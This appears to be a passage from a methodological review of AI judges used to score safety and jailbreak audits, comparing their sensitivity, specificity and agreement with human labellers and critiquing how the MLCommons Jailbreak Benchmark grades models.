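Without memory, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a precision of 0.69. With memory, its sensitivity was 0.99 and its precision was 0.61. A third label marked violations that memory had caused. The judge found all 81 of these but also flagged 80 other pairs, for a sensitivity of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50.

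Memory raised the assistants' unsafe rate by 11 percentage points according to the human labeler and by 20 according to the judge. The judge overstated the increase because its false alarms were nearly four times as common on replies written with memory as on those written without it.

In about half of the disagreements, the judge had flagged ordinary professional work. In another fifth, it cited information that wasn't in the reply. For instance, it flagged an assistant for revealing details about a patient whose test results were in the retrieved memory, but the reply never mentioned the patient.

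Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such false alarms raise the unsafe rate by the same amount however much the assistant remembers, so they can't create the upward trend that the study found. The audit shows that false alarms depend on whether memory is present, but the paper doesn't break them down by the amount of memory, so the audit doesn't establish that the increase is constant. If longer memories give the judge more irrelevant details to confuse with the reply, false alarms could also become more common as memory grows. Human labels at several memory lengths would show whether they do.

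### What 90% agreement with experts means

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports a much better result for GPT-5.1 as a judge of attack outputs. On 100 randomly chosen responses, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time (95% confidence interval, 83% to 95%). Pairs of experts agreed only 82% of the time on average. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the judge is a reliable substitute for expert evaluation.

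These percentages are not directly comparable, because a majority of three experts makes fewer random mistakes than one expert. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts agree 82% of the time, as in the study. A fourth expert of the same quality would agree with the majority of the other three about 88% of the time. The judge's 90% is close to what we would expect from another expert, so it doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert.

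The agreement figure also doesn't show whether the judge can identify the rarer label. Golchin and Wetter omit kappa because one label dominates the sample. If 85% of the responses were unsafe, a judge that labelled every response unsafe would reach 85% agreement, which is within the confidence interval for the reported 90%. Publishing the counts for the four combinations of judge and human label would show how often the judge gets the rarer label right.

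Random samples tend to include many easy cases, but some audits deliberately look for hard ones. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a 240-response audit that included extra cases on which automatic judges disagreed. When two judges give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. If such cases made up half of a sample, the two judges' average accuracy would be only 75% even if both judged every other case correctly.

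In that audit, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of 132 responses, or 78%. This figure excludes the other 108 responses because the raters considered them ambiguous or only partly compliant. Excluding them made the task easier, although the sampling had made it harder.

### Putting the audits on the same scale

Accuracy depends on the share of unsafe responses, so the audits are easier to compare by the average of sensitivity and specificity. This average equals accuracy on a balanced set, and it is 50% for any judge that always gives the same answer.

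| Audit | Responses with reference labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* (mean of four judges) | Only those another judge had flagged | not given | not given | 53% or 57% |
| Yang and colleagues (seven guard models) | All responses to disguised requests, labelled mostly by models | 23–64% | 31–97% | 37–76% |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Responses to 15 prompts under 10 attacks | 84% | 62% | 73% |
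| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Random samples within chosen groups | 76% | 98% | 87% |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, with memory | Office assistants' replies | 99% | 83% | 91% |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, without memory | Office assistants' replies | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The remaining differences still don't show which judge is best, because sensitivity and specificity also depend on how difficult the responses are. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of clear refusals and 50% of safe answers that discuss a dangerous topic. If three quarters of the safe responses in an audit are answers of the second kind, the judge's false positive rate is 38%. If only a fifth are, the same judge's rate is under 12%.

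Audits also define harm differently, so the same verdict on the same text can be right in one audit and wrong in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a partial answer as harmful even if it wouldn't work, while Golchin and Wetter's five-point safety scale counts "moderately unsafe" responses as safe.

### How MLCommons checks its own grading

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* compares how often eight models give hazardous responses before and after an attack. Its judges first look for a refusal and decode any disguised text. They then score the response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response hazardous.

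To check the judges, the developers collected 859 human-labelled responses from 12 models. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for acceptability and 0.63 for practical help. One reviewer labelled the other 819. The labelled set contains no responses to two of the attacks, which were added to the benchmark too late.

The developers used these labels to choose among candidate groups of judges. If they also calculated the chosen group's error rates from the same labels, those rates are probably somewhat too low, because the group may have scored best on this set partly by chance.

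The false positive rate of 37.9% can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the average measured hazard rates were 11.08% on plain prompts and 18.65% under attack. If the judges flag hazardous responses at least as often as safe ones, their false positive rate can't be higher than those figures. Correcting the benchmark's results with the labelled set's error rates would therefore give negative hazard rates. The labelled set probably contained more borderline answers and fewer clear refusals than the benchmark.

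The developers instead grade each model by dividing its measured hazard rate by that of a reference model. A model is graded "Good" if this ratio is between 0.5 and 1.5, and "Poor" if it is 3 or more. They expect the division to cancel part of the error that all models share, but false alarms add to both rates and push the ratio towards 1. Suppose the judges have a sensitivity of 84% and a false positive rate of 10%. If the true hazard rates are 2% for the reference and 8% for another model, the measured rates are about 11.5% and 15.9%. The second model is four times as hazardous as the reference and should be graded "Poor", but it is graded "Good" because its measured ratio is 1.4.

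The top grade, "Excellent", requires a measured hazard rate of 0.1% or less. With a judge whose false positive rate is 10%, even a perfectly safe model could not be expected to earn it.

Judge errors may also affect comparisons between plain prompts and attacks. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had lower measured hazard rates under attack than on plain prompts. The developers suggest that these models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or that the judges may have failed to decode hazardous responses. Human labels for a sample of each model's responses in both conditions would help distinguish these explanations. For the next version, the developers plan a larger set of labels with disagreements resolved. They recommend drawing it from more models, because the labels varied more between models than between reviewers.
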